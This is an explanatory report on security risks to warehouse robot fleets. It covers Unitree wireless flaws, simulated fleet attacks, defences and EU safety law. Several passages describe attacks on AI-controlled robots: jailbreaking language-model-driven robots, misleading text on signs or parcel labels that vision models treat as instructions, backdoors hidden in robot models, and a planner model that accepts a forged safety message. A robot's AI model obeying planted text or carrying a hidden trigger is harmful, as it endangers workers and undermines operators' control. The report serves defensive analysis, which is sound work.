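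*Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a summary by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes a design flaw in the wireless setup of five robot models from the Chinese maker Unitree: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1, R1 and H1. An attacker within radio range could gain full control of the robot's computer without touching it.

An attacker who controlled one robot could use it to attack others within range in the same way. At GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, researchers showed that they could hijack a robot by voice command or short-range wireless and reach others nearby, including robots that were not in use. They needed about a minute to take over a Unitree humanoid.

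Attacks like these could bypass one of a warehouse's main defences, the separation of the robots' network from the office network. That separation keeps out an intruder who arrives by email, but it doesn't stop one robot from contacting another directly over Bluetooth. Robots parked side by side at their chargers would be close enough. The attack couldn't spread to robots without the flaw, so a mixed fleet should lose fewer machines than a uniform one.

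Recorded Future also describes an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. In 2025 researchers reported that outsiders could use it to find the robots around the world and watch live video from those that were online. They could also take full control of robots whose owners had kept the factory password. The humanoid G1 sent sensor data to outside servers every 300 seconds without its operator's knowledge. In a warehouse, that data could reveal the layout and where the valuable goods are.

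It's unclear how much these flaws matter to warehouses today. Humanoid robots have begun to work in logistics, and the logistics company GXO calls its agreement with Agility Robotics their first formal commercial deployment. But the Unitree findings don't cover Agility's robots. Recorded Future does not give Unitree's response or a safe software version for the wireless flaw, so anyone buying one of the five models should get both from Unitree in writing.

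### Misleading words and signs

An attacker can sometimes manipulate a robot that uses a language or vision model by putting the right words where the robot will hear or see them, without breaking into its software.

In a study cited by Gong and colleagues, researchers jailbroke two robots controlled by language models, the Unitree Go2 and the small, wheeled Clearpath Jackal, and got them to carry out harmful actions. The researchers had to be able to give the robots instructions, so in a warehouse the attacker would need to be an employee or someone who had taken over an employee's account. In a second study, researchers manipulated robots through spoken conversation, so a visitor within earshot might also be able to carry out an attack.

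Attacks that use written text need even less access. According to Recorded Future, researchers steered systems for automated driving, drone landing and object tracking by placing misleading text in view of their cameras. The software worked as designed, but the model treated words in the scene, even those on an ordinary sign, as instructions.

None of these demonstrations took place in a warehouse. A sign would also be unlikely to affect most warehouse vehicles, since they get their orders from a fleet manager. The risk would be greater for a picking robot that uses a vision-language model to read labels and decide what to do with a parcel, because anyone who can send a parcel to the site can put text in front of the robot's cameras. A cautious design would use the model's reading of a label only to identify the goods, and would take the destination from the WMS.

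Attackers can also tamper with a robot's model or other software before the robot receives it. Gong and colleagues cite researchers who planted hidden behaviour in a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and another attack that hid malicious code in a security package for robot software. Both attacks require access to something the operator downloads and trusts, so watching the warehouse floor for suspicious signs wouldn't help against either.

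### What the attacks have and haven't shown

A warehouse operator would worry most about tests in which an attack disabled a safety function, took control of many robots at once, or started outside the building.

| Robots | Where the attacker starts | Safety function lost | More than one robot | Usual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aethon TUG | Any connection to the server, which at some hospitals was open to the internet | Not shown | Yes, robots at several hospitals | Hospital deliveries |
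| MiR100 and MiR200, 2020 | The robot's internal network | Yes | Not shown | Logistics, factories, hospitals |
| MiR robots and fleet software before 3.0.0 | A user account | Not shown | Possible through the fleet software, not shown | Logistics, factories, hospitals |
| Universal Robots UR3 | A program on the arm's controller | Not shown | Not shown | Industrial work beside people |
| Unitree walking robots | Radio range | Not shown | Yes, robots near one another | Varied |
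| Go2 and Jackal with language models | Ability to instruct the robot | Not shown | Not shown | Varied |

No robot in the table has a "yes" for both a lost safety function and control of several machines. An attacker could try to combine the results, for example by using a hijacked fleet manager to reach every safety controller on a site, but the fleet manager shouldn't be able to connect to those controllers on a well-designed site.

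The hospital tests are the best evidence for attacks from outside, but they succeeded because the servers were open to the internet. They don't show that an attacker could get from the internet into a properly separated robot network. To reach one, an intruder would first have to get through the office systems or a supplier's connection, and robot researchers rarely include this step in their tests.

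Mayoral-Vilches reported the MiR flaws to CISA, helped run Alias's campaign and wrote the thesis, so these three sources are not independent of one another. They are still credible, because MiR told CISA which versions had the flaws, and Lockheed Martin's team independently found other flaws.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these tests because researchers seldom publish attacks that don't work. A robot that withstood a month of testing may never appear in the literature.

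### Testing the defences

Researchers have published fewer trials of defences on physical robots than demonstrations of attacks. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation and Packet Timing* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence trial at Texas A&M University. A zero-trust system keeps checking each device and message instead of trusting whatever is already on the network. The trial used a single TurtleBot3, a small research robot, rather than a fleet. It followed an oval path while a remote computer sent it speed commands over Wi-Fi.

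The first defence was a security chip that proves the robot's identity and checks its software at start-up. This added 314 milliseconds, which a warehouse would hardly notice on a vehicle that restarts once a shift. Gonzales and colleagues did not report testing the chip against a cloned robot, so they measured the delay but not how well the check works. A start-up check also can't catch forged commands that reach a genuine robot while it is driving.

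For that, the team monitored the network while attacking it in four ways. Each had a different effect on the robot:

- Cutting the wireless link made the robot veer off its path. The robot's own connection was down, so the usual network measurements were unavailable, but a separate device listening to the radio traffic raised the alarm.
- Flooding the robot with network traffic caused wide turns and late steering. The share of lost messages rose from at most 0.08% to between 0.4% and 1.6%, and the monitor detected the surge.
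- Flooding it with connection requests made it stop repeatedly. Here too the monitor raised an alarm, although losses never exceeded 0.4%.
- Changing the speed commands on their way to the robot gave the attackers control of its movement. The usual measures of network quality barely changed.

The small losses show that an operator can't judge physical danger from network quality alone. The effects also depend on how the robot receives its orders. The TurtleBot3 needed a steady stream of 50 commands per second, whereas a VDA 5050 vehicle that loses contact still has a released route to finish.

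To detect the changed commands, the team hid a pattern in their timing. If Δᵢ is the normal gap before command *i*, the controller uses a slightly altered gap:

Δ′ᵢ = Δᵢ + *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds. The robot then examines the shape of the last 250 gaps, or five seconds of driving, by calculating their kurtosis:

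*K* = mean[(Δ′ᵢ − *m*)⁴] / (mean[(Δ′ᵢ − *m*)²])²

where *m* is the average gap. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. In normal driving *K* stayed between 2.8 and 3.2. An attacker who intercepts each command, changes it and sends it on also disturbs the timing, and the system raises an alarm if *K* falls below 2.0 or rises above 4.5.

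The timing check detected the attack in 20 out of 20 trials. A separate check, which compared the addresses of devices on the network with a fixed list, detected the interception in 10 out of 10. Without an attack, the timing check was correct in 19 out of 20 trials, which implies one false alarm.

These results from a small trial are promising, but the method has an unexplained problem. At 50 commands a second, the normal gap between commands is 0.02 seconds, the same as the standard deviation of the random change. About 16% of the altered gaps would therefore be negative, which is impossible because the controller can't send a command before the previous one. The actual timing must differ from the formula in some way that Gonzales and colleagues don't describe, which would make the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

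The trial's 20 attacks are also too few to show that the detector rarely misses one. If it missed a fraction *q* of attacks, it would catch 20 in a row with probability (1 − *q*)²⁰. That probability is 5% when *q* is about 14%, so the trial can't rule out a detector that misses one attack in eight.

False alarms might be the bigger obstacle in a warehouse. If each attack-free trial corresponds to one five-second window, each robot has 720 windows an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 20 would then mean 36 false alarms an hour per robot, or 3,600 for a fleet of 100. The true rate could be much lower, because one error in 20 trials is too little data for a good estimate. An operator could require several alarms in a row before stopping a robot, but the attacker would then control it for longer. At 1.5 metres per second, the speed in the MiR collision test, a robot travels 7.5 metres in one window.

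Cryptographic signatures are an alternative to timing checks. If the controller signs every command, the robot can reject a forged one before it moves. The Texas team avoided cryptography because of the load it puts on small computers, and the TurtleBot3 runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. That reason is weaker for warehouse robots with more computing power, such as the unnamed AMR that Alias studied, which has an industrial PC on board. However, signatures would not stop an attacker who controls the fleet manager, because the false orders would carry a valid signature.

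## Simulated attacks on robot fleets

Most of the tests on real robots involved one machine or a few. Testing a whole fleet is harder because a collision could injure someone and the robots would have to stop their normal work. To study how an attack affects dozens of robots at once, researchers usually simulate the warehouse on a computer. They can then compare runs of the same warehouse with and without the attack.

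Most of the simulations divide the floor into cells and time into steps, as Li and colleagues did.

### How one detour spreads

A common way to keep robots apart is to plan their routes one after another. The planner finds the shortest route for the first robot and reserves each cell on it for the step when the robot will be there. Each later robot gets the best route that avoids the existing reservations. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Bin Khalid and Min, 2026) uses a shared reservation table of this kind, which also records moves between cells so that two robots can't swap places.

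Suppose that robot A can't use its normal aisle and has to cross cell X instead. The planner gives A its new route first, then plans B and C again:

| Cell | Reservations before | Reservations after A's detour |
|---|---|---|
| X | B at step 3 | A at step 3, B at step 4 |
| Y | B at step 4, C at step 5 | B at step 5, C at step 6 |

C is now a step late, although it never came near A, because B took its place at Y after losing its own place at X.

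The planner could instead keep the reservations of B and C and fit A around them, so A would wait a step and the others would be on time. Bin Khalid and Min's planner does this when only some robots need new routes. This helps less on a full floor because, as Li and colleagues point out, new routes for a few robots then affect almost all the others.

The order of planning matters too, since a robot planned late may have no free path left. Emanuelsson, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues (2022), in *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning*, ran 200 simulated delivery jobs for each fleet size. With 200 robots, a planner that used a fixed order finished about 60% of the runs without a collision. Their planner tried a new random order whenever a plan would cause an immediate collision, and it finished every run.

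A robot that stops permanently blocks its cell, so the planner has to route every new job around it. In an aisle one robot wide, it also cuts off access to whatever is behind it.

### When the planner knows what has failed

Fleets can stop without any fault or attacker. In a deadlock, two or more robots wait for each other and none can move. Li and colleagues give an example in which two robots meet head-on in a corridor. When their planner checks for collisions only two steps ahead, the most efficient plan is for both robots to wait and go through later. The planner finds the same plan each time it runs, so the robots wait forever. If it checks three steps ahead, it sends one robot the long way round and both arrive.

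Li and colleagues therefore make the planner look further ahead whenever too few robots are getting closer to their goals. A single robot may still never get to cross a busy stream of traffic, because holding up the stream would lower the total output.

Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, compared conventional rules for handling deadlocks with robots that had learned by trial and error in simulation. The learned behaviour did better on complicated, congested floors. Where the robots had plenty of room, the rules performed about as well and needed less computing. An operator who can't change the software may be able to reduce deadlocks by leaving more space or running fewer robots.

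Emanuelsson and colleagues tested complete breakdowns by freezing up to 20% of 100 robots on a grid of 47 by 115 cells, starting at a random moment. The planner treated the frozen robots as obstacles and gave their jobs to the others. In 50 tests, the remaining robots drove around the frozen ones and kept working.

Twenty percent was the largest share they tested, so it isn't a breaking point. The floor was also fairly empty, with robots on fewer than 2% of the cells. Twenty dead robots would be much harder to get around on a floor as crowded as Li and colleagues' densest floor.

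Emanuelsson and colleagues don't report how much output the fleet lost, but Li and colleagues' results for a simulated sorting centre allow a rough estimate. With 1,000 robots, the fleet reached about 28.0 goals per step, and with 800 it reached 23.4, or 16% fewer. Going from 500 robots to 400 reduced output by 19%. Losing a fifth of the robots therefore reduces output by somewhat less than a fifth, at least if someone takes the broken ones off the floor. Robots that break down in the aisles would reduce it more.

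All of this depends on Emanuelsson and colleagues' assumption that the planner knows which robots have failed. Without that information, the planner would keep reserving cells along a failed robot's old route and send other robots through the cell where it stopped. An ordinary breakdown usually shows up soon because the robot reports an error or stops reporting, but a compromised robot can keep reporting that it is working normally.

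### Robots that leave their route in secret

Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *HOLA Robots*, studied an attacker who controls one or more robots in a centrally planned fleet. The attacker wants to drive a robot into a forbidden area without the fleet manager noticing, for example into an aisle the operator has closed because someone is working there. They call this a plan-deviation attack.

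In their model, the fleet manager tracks the robots by the positions they report. A compromised robot can leave its route while reporting positions along it. As long as it doesn't hit or obstruct another robot, every report the fleet manager receives looks normal.

In Wardega and colleagues' first defence, each robot reports which other robots it sees. The fleet manager has the plan, so it can work out which robots each one should see at every step. It raises an alarm if a robot reports another in the wrong place or doesn't report one it should see. Fixed cameras could also supply sightings.

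Sightings alone aren't enough, because a compromised robot that knows the others' routes can pick a moment when nobody will pass. The second defence limits how far ahead the robots know each other's routes. Suppose a compromised robot needs five steps to slip into a closed aisle and return. If the fleet manager has announced all the routes for the next five steps, the attacker can check that the trip will go unseen. If the manager has announced only two, another robot might turn into the aisle at step three, so an attacker that moves only when certain of going unseen would stay on its route.

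Before each announcement, the fleet manager checks whether any robot could be certain of leaving its route unseen. If so, it announces fewer steps at a time, down to one if necessary. Wardega and colleagues proved that a cautious attacker never leaves the route when the announcements pass this check. About 2% of the scenarios failed the check even with one step at a time, but the check is conservative, so a failure doesn't prove that an attack would work.

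They also simulated a bold attacker, who takes the chance. The simulations used 100 grids of 32 by 32 cells, with 10 to 100 robots that could see only the cells next to them. The table gives the share of intrusions into the forbidden area that the fleet manager missed:

| What the fleet manager checks | One step announced | More than 25 steps announced |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's own position reports | 80% | up to about 94% |
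| Position reports and sightings | 16% | up to about 64% |

Sightings help most when the robots know little about what comes next. With both defences in use and 100 robots on the grid, the fleet manager missed 22% of the bold attacks.

Crowding helps the defender here. When other robots saw the attacker at least once every 10 steps, every scenario passed the check against the cautious attacker. When up to 40 steps could pass without a sighting, the bold attacker succeeded about 70% of the time. Roomier floors have fewer deadlocks but more unobserved areas.

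The proof has a gap, because it assumes that compromised robots don't know about each other and can't cooperate. If two did cooperate, one could falsely report that it had seen the other in the right place. An attacker who had taken over several robots through the same flaw could probably arrange this. A bold attacker is also certain to succeed if the robot starts close to the forbidden area and far from any other robot.

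Short announcements also have a drawback, because a VDA 5050 vehicle that got its route one step at a time would stop whenever a message came late. A less disruptive measure might be to set the message broker so that each robot can read only its own orders. An attacker who hijacked a robot would then see that robot's route for some way ahead, but not when the others would pass.

### False positions

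Some robots avoid each other without a central planner by broadcasting their positions and speeds and steering around the rest. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes Raven, a program that searches for attacks on such robots. The attacker falsifies one robot's reported position to make a different robot swerve. Each attack has one of five goals: a collision with another robot, a collision with an obstacle, herding a robot into a chosen area, deadlock, or delay.

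Raven was tested on two methods of avoiding collisions: ORCA, which calculates a safe speed and direction at each step, and GLAS, which learned from examples. Raven could use up to five false messages. It found a working attack in all 10 runs for every goal, except for one herding run on GLAS that ran out of time. On ORCA, one false message was enough for any goal. On GLAS, which changes speed more smoothly, three of the five goals took at least three messages.

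The messages had to be well chosen. Five random messages caused a collision in 10% of runs and never herded or delayed a robot. Raven also required the avoidance method and each robot's start and destination, which an outsider wouldn't normally know. Timing mattered too. In a separate test, Yeke and colleagues shifted one successful deadlock attack by up to two seconds, and it worked in three of five tries.

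The false positions stayed within the normal error of satellite positioning, so two standard alarms didn't go off. After Yeke and colleagues made the alarms more sensitive, the better one caught 89% of the false readings, but only 39% of its alarms were correct.

The results apply only partly to warehouses. Yeke and colleagues worked on drones and assumed that the robots had no cameras or similar sensors to check each other's positions. Warehouse vehicles commonly have laser scanners, and a false message doesn't stop a scanner from detecting a real robot. The more likely harm in a warehouse is therefore delay, as vehicles brake or turn for robots that aren't there. This matters most for AMRs, because an AGV on a fixed route has little freedom to swerve.

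Most of the evidence comes from simulations with up to eight robots. The exception is a flight test with three small drones in a room six metres square, where the attack made one drone take the longer way around an obstacle. Yeke and colleagues expect that targeting a single robot will get harder as a fleet grows, while the side effects on the others will spread further. When other robots stood between the falsified robot and its victim, the attack needed about 10 messages instead of five.

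They recommend authenticating the messages and smoothing sudden changes in the reported positions. Authentication would stop an outsider from forging reports, but a compromised robot with valid credentials could still report a false position.

### A false obstacle

In Bin Khalid and Min's simulation, every robot works properly, but the planner acts on a false report. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, assigns jobs and handles incoming messages, while conventional software works out the routes. Partway through the work, the model receives a message, supposedly from a safety official, that falsely reports certain cells as blocked. Bin Khalid and Min assumed that the model accepts the message, so their results measure the effects of a successful deception, not how often one would succeed.

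The warehouse is a grid of 48 by 28 cells with three pickup points. Teams of 3, 6, 9 or 12 robots each collect one item and deliver it to their own drop-off points. A robot can see two cells in any direction. The false report arrives during the first fifth of the job and takes one of four forms:

- Low impact puts a single false obstacle on the routes of some of the robots, or all of them.
- High impact puts a bar of two to five false obstacles on every robot's route.
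- Mixed impact combines single cells and bars on the routes with others that lie near the routes or far from them.
- A "kill" report seals off the drop-off points of one or more robots.

Bin Khalid and Min collected 15 successful repetitions for each team size and type of report. In each repetition, they compared several responses to the same false report of obstacles. The simplest is to believe the report and route every robot around the supposed obstacles. Three others send robots to check first. One sends as few as possible and halts the rest, and another sends every robot. The third also sends as few as possible, but uses a fixed rule to decide whether each remaining robot continues, detours or stops.

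The researchers' own method, Verify–Adapt–Hold, uses a second copy of the language model to assign roles to the robots. Some go to verify the report, some adapt by taking a provisional detour, and the rest hold their original routes. The choice between adapting and holding depends on whether the inspectors would be in position before a robot reached a cell reported as blocked. If any robot sees that such a cell is clear, the planner opens it at once and shortens the detours. Inspectors first check the false obstacles that lie on a robot's route, and the others can wait until robots are free.

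The measure of success is the cascade containment ratio, or CCR. A cascade here is the spread of changed routes through the fleet. For each run, the extra travel of a response is

*D* = Σ max(0, *c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ⁰)

where *c*ᵢ is the number of cells that robot *i* travels and *c*ᵢ⁰ is the number it travels when there is no false report. Adding up *D* over the 15 repetitions gives

CCR = 1 − Σ*D*(response) / Σ*D*(believing the lie)

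A CCR of 1 means no extra travel, and 0 means as much as believing the lie. At −1 the response costs twice as much extra travel as believing it. The table compares Verify–Adapt–Hold with the method that sends as few inspectors as possible, which was the best of the simpler ones in all but one case:

| Report | Response | 3 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Verify–Adapt–Hold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
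| Low | Fewest inspectors | −3.89 | −1.31 | −1.36 | −1.16 |
| High | Verify–Adapt–Hold | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| High | Fewest inspectors | −5.49 | −1.25 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Mixed | Verify–Adapt–Hold | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Mixed | Fewest inspectors | −16.60 | −4.12 | −3.22 | −3.87 |

Verify–Adapt–Hold scored between 0.60 and 1.00 in every condition except three robots under high impact. All three simpler ways of checking scored below zero in every condition. Sending every robot was the worst. With three robots and a mixed report, it scored −22.10, which means it caused about 23 times as much extra travel as believing the lie.

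### Why checking can cost more than the lie

Driving around a false obstacle is cheap. A robot that meets one blocked cell on a straight route needs about two extra moves to get past it. A robot that goes to look at a cell 10 moves off its route needs 20 extra moves to get there and back. If the lie affects only one robot, checking it this way gives

CCR = 1 − 20/2 = −9

Inspection helps more when it saves many robots a long detour. Under high impact, the score of the method with the fewest inspectors rose from −5.49 with three robots to −0.05 with 12. Verify–Adapt–Hold avoids most of the delay by letting robots keep working unless the false obstacles are about to affect them. With three robots and a false bar across every route, they couldn't keep working. One robot had to inspect while the other two waited or detoured, and this delayed the fleet more than the detours alone would have.

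CCR counts distance but not waiting, so Bin Khalid and Min also measured the time until the last delivery. Verify–Adapt–Hold stayed close to the undisturbed time except when the report sealed off drop-off points. The fixed rule was the slowest in almost every condition, even though its robots travelled about as far as those under the method with the fewest inspectors. Its inspectors and working robots got in each other's way in the corridors.

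The scoring also favours Verify–Adapt–Hold because CCR stops counting at the last delivery, so inspections postponed until after it do not affect the score. A real warehouse may work around the clock and have no last delivery. The postponed inspections would then either take a robot away from its work or never happen, leaving the false obstacles on the planner's list.

The "kill" reports have no CCR because the robots that believe them can't finish. Sealing a drop-off point on this grid takes at most four false obstacles. Emanuelsson and colleagues' fleet kept working with a fifth of its robots dead because the planner had their locations. Here no robot is faulty, but those that believe the false reports still can't deliver. With six or nine robots, the simplest inspection method, immediately sending the fewest inspectors, finished sooner than Verify–Adapt–Hold, which sent no inspectors to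 the sealed drop-off points until the remaining jobs had become impossible.

The largest team had 12 robots, so the experiment doesn't show how a lie would spread through several hundred. Every robot also reported truthfully what it saw, whereas Wardega and colleagues' attacker would falsify those reports. The copy of the language model that assigned the inspections never saw the original message, but it could still fail in the same way as the copy that had accepted the lie, because both were the same model.

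The biggest gap in the experiment is that every report was false. A real report of a blocked aisle may be true, and the obstacle may be a spill or an injured worker. Believing a false report adds a few metres of driving, but ignoring a true one could do much more harm. Bin Khalid and Min leave partly true reports, larger fleets and real robots for later work. Until then, it seems safer to believe a report that requires only a short detour, or to close that part of the floor until a person has looked. Sending robots to inspect makes more sense when believing the report would cut off a drop-off point or a dock door.

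## Safe-stop functions: standards, laws and formal proofs

A planner that acts on a false report may send a vehicle into an aisle where someone is working. The vehicle should still stop in time, because its safety functions work whatever the planner does. Safe stops turn many attacks that could have injured someone into a halt, but they also give attackers who only want a halt an easy way to cause one.

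### When a scanner detects a person

Many warehouse vehicles carry a laser scanner just above the floor. It sweeps a beam across the space ahead many times a second and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The installer sets a protective field, an area in front of the vehicle that has to stay clear, and often a larger warning field around it.

When a picker enters a vehicle's warning field, the vehicle slows down. If they enter the protective field, the scanner drops the signal it normally sends to the safety controller, and the controller makes the vehicle brake. A broken cable also interrupts the signal, so it stops the vehicle too. The fleet manager is not involved in the stop and only receives a report afterwards.

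The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for these vehicles, ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023). Under the standard, a halt like this one is a protective stop. The standard also defines automatic restart, in which the vehicle sets off again without outside input once the cause of the stop has gone, in this case once the picker has left the field.

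The protective field has to be longer than the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the time before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. A vehicle that travels at 1.5 metres per second, whose brakes act after 0.3 seconds and slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs about 1.6 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second it needs 2.6. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary of *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the brakes must be able to stop the vehicle within the range of its person detection, and a stop must begin if the vehicle exceeds its rated speed.

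### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

| Stop category | What happens | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once, and brakes or friction halt the machine | Faults in the controls, and machines that can halt abruptly without danger |
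| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then lose power | Vehicles with tall or loose loads |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and keep their power | Short pauses, such as waiting for traffic |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but the jolt can topple a load. Category 1 is gentler but needs the drives to work for a moment longer, so designers usually add a safeguard that cuts the power if the machine doesn't slow as it should. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine could move again at any time. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), allows such a stop only if the machine monitors and maintains the standstill.

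### When someone presses an emergency stop

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, permits only stop categories 0 and 1. When a worker hits the red button on a vehicle, the button locks in the pressed position and interrupts a circuit. The safety controller halts the vehicle, and the stop lasts until someone releases the button. Under the European Union's regulation, releasing the button must not restart the machine, but only allow it to be restarted by a separate action.

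The emergency stop button on a vehicle normally stops only that vehicle, while a button on the wall or at the control desk may stop a whole area or the entire fleet. The regulation requires a stop control to stop connected equipment too if leaving it running would be dangerous, so a fault in one robot doesn't necessarily have to stop the whole fleet.

*No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) reports that a local problem, such as a fallen object or a faulty robot, can stop an entire fleet. The paper also cites earlier work in which fleet-wide emergency stops caused further collisions between vehicles. One possible reason is that vehicles with different loads and speeds need different distances to stop.

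### When the network drops

A VDA 5050 vehicle that loses contact finishes its released route under the control of its ordinary software. Its scanner stays active throughout, so the vehicle should still stop for a person in its path.

Some sites also send emergency stops by radio. Usually the transmitter sends a steady "all clear" signal, and the vehicle stops if the signal is missing for longer than a set time. The European Union requires remote-controlled machines to behave this way. For all machines, its regulation also prohibits several dangerous responses to a lost or restored connection, including an unexpected start, a dropped load and a failure to obey a stop command already given.

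An attacker who jams the radio can therefore halt these vehicles too, even if they meet all the rules.

### Safety circuits and ordinary software

Designers keep the parts that carry out safety functions separate from the software that handles routes, maps and orders. ISO 13849-1 grades these parts from performance level a to e by how often they fail dangerously, meaning that the safety function cannot act when someone needs it. Person detection on a driverless vehicle typically has to reach level d, or fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

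For a fleet of 100 vehicles that each run 5,000 hours a year, the limit works out as

100 × 5,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.5

or at most one dangerous failure every two years across the fleet. Level d designs often use two channels that check each other, so that a single fault causes a stop instead of disabling the protection.

The calculation covers random faults but not deliberate ones. In a test on a MiR robot, Alias Robotics researchers used a factory password to reprogram the safety controller without any component failing. Having two channels offers little protection if the same password gives access to both.

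European law will also require the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to carry out the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the order to move. An attacker who hijacks the fleet manager might therefore send a compliant vehicle to the wrong aisle, but shouldn't be able to drive it into a person.

### What the standards ask of makers and operators

ISO 3691-4 applies mainly to the robot's maker, who has to provide the brakes, person detection, speed monitoring and emergency stop. An annex on preparing the floor applies to the installer and the operator. The operator has to decide, for example, which areas people may not enter and which are only for trained staff.

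The standard excludes the extra hazards of freezer work, so the operator of a frozen-food warehouse needs a separate assessment of how well its vehicles stop on an icy floor. It also excludes trucks made before its publication in June 2023 and trucks guided only by rails, which probably include the robots that run on top of storage grids. None of the other standards that it requires users to follow is about cybersecurity.

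For robotic arms, the equivalent is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the cell that an integrator builds around it. The new edition includes the rules for arms that work close to people, which ISO previously published separately. It also requires makers and integrators to consider whether a cyberattack could make the robot unsafe and, if so, to protect against it. An arm mounted on a vehicle must meet both ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4.

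The IEC 62443 series is the main set of standards for protecting the networks behind these machines. It gives separate duties to the operator, the companies that install and maintain the system, and the makers of its parts. The operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls every connection between them. A safety controller would normally have its own zone, which the office network can't reach.

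Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 guards against accidental misuse, and level 4 against attackers with specialist skills and large resources. Security measures must not interfere with essential functions such as safety. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords must not block the emergency stop.

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the European Union, a maker that follows a standard on the official list can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker that uses another method has to show that it works.

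### European rules against tampering

The Machinery Regulation contains the most direct legal rules on attacks against machines. The European Union requires makers to:

- design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation
- protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption
- ensure that connecting another device does not make the machine dangerous
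- have the machine show which safety software it is running, and record any change to its software or settings.

A remote-controlled machine must also respond only to its intended control units. Aethon's hospital robots probably would not have met that rule, because their server accepted commands from anyone who could connect to it.

These duties concern safety, because the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A forged order that sends a box of phones to the wrong address injures nobody, and neither does an attack that only halts the site. The rules against tampering therefore don't require a maker to prevent either one.

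The Cyber Resilience Act covers more of these cases because it applies to most products with digital parts. Makers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for the product's support period, usually at least five years. They must also protect the availability of essential functions. The act covers the maker's cloud services if the product can't perform one of its functions without them, which would include many supplier-hosted fleet managers.

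It puts these duties on makers, while other laws require some operators to plan for continuity. In December 2026 most of the new requirements do not yet apply:

| Rule | Already in force | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | The general safety duties for new machines | Ends when the Machinery Regulation takes over on 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | National penalty rules, since 20 October 2026 | Makers' safety duties, including protection against tampering, from 20 January 2027 |
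| AI requirements for machines | None specific to machinery | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe security incidents, since 11 September 2026 | Secure design, updates and the other main duties, from 11 December 2027 |

A maker that learns of an attack on one of its products must already send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market, so a warehouse with ten-year-old robots could benefit from the reports. The rest of the act won't require anyone to fix those robots.

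The new tampering rules won't cover existing vehicles, and dealers may keep selling machines that makers placed on the market before 20 January 2027. One exception is a substantial modification, meaning a physical or digital change that the maker didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to need further safeguards. An operator that rewrites a vehicle's software should check whether the change qualifies, because if it does, the operator could take on the maker's duties.

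Makers are also short of detailed guidance. EN 50742, a European standard on protecting machinery against corruption, will cover the regulation's tampering clauses. According to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions, work on it began in summer 2024, and a final draft followed in 2026 after public consultation. An earlier draft, described in VDE Verlag's *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers accidental and malicious corruption that creates hazards. A draft doesn't give makers the legal presumption of compliance that an officially listed standard does. Euronorm's trade guide *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* also points makers to IEC 62443-4-2, which sets security requirements for individual components.

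The rules for AI in safety functions, such as a camera system that recognises people, changed in July, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took machines out of the main high-risk rules of the AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, so that makers don't have to assess the same machine twice, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until those requirements are written, makers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

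### Stopping a site with false alarms

A safety function has to react to a possible danger before anyone can confirm it. An attacker can exploit this by imitating the danger:

| False trigger | Access needed | What stops | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object in the scanner's field | Presence on the floor | One vehicle and any queue behind it | Often by itself, once the object has gone |
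| An emergency stop button | Presence on the floor or at a control desk | One vehicle, an area or the fleet, depending on the installation | Someone releases the button and restarts the machines |
| A blocked radio signal | Radio range | Vehicles in the area | After the signal returns, sometimes with a manual restart |
| A false report of danger | An account or message the planner trusts | Whatever the planner closes | Someone checks the report |

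Under the Machinery Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine that needs remote supervision must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. This prevents robots from working when no one can respond to an alert, but it could also let an attacker who disables the supervision system halt every vehicle that depends on it. The effect would depend on how long a gap in supervision the maker allows before the vehicles stop.

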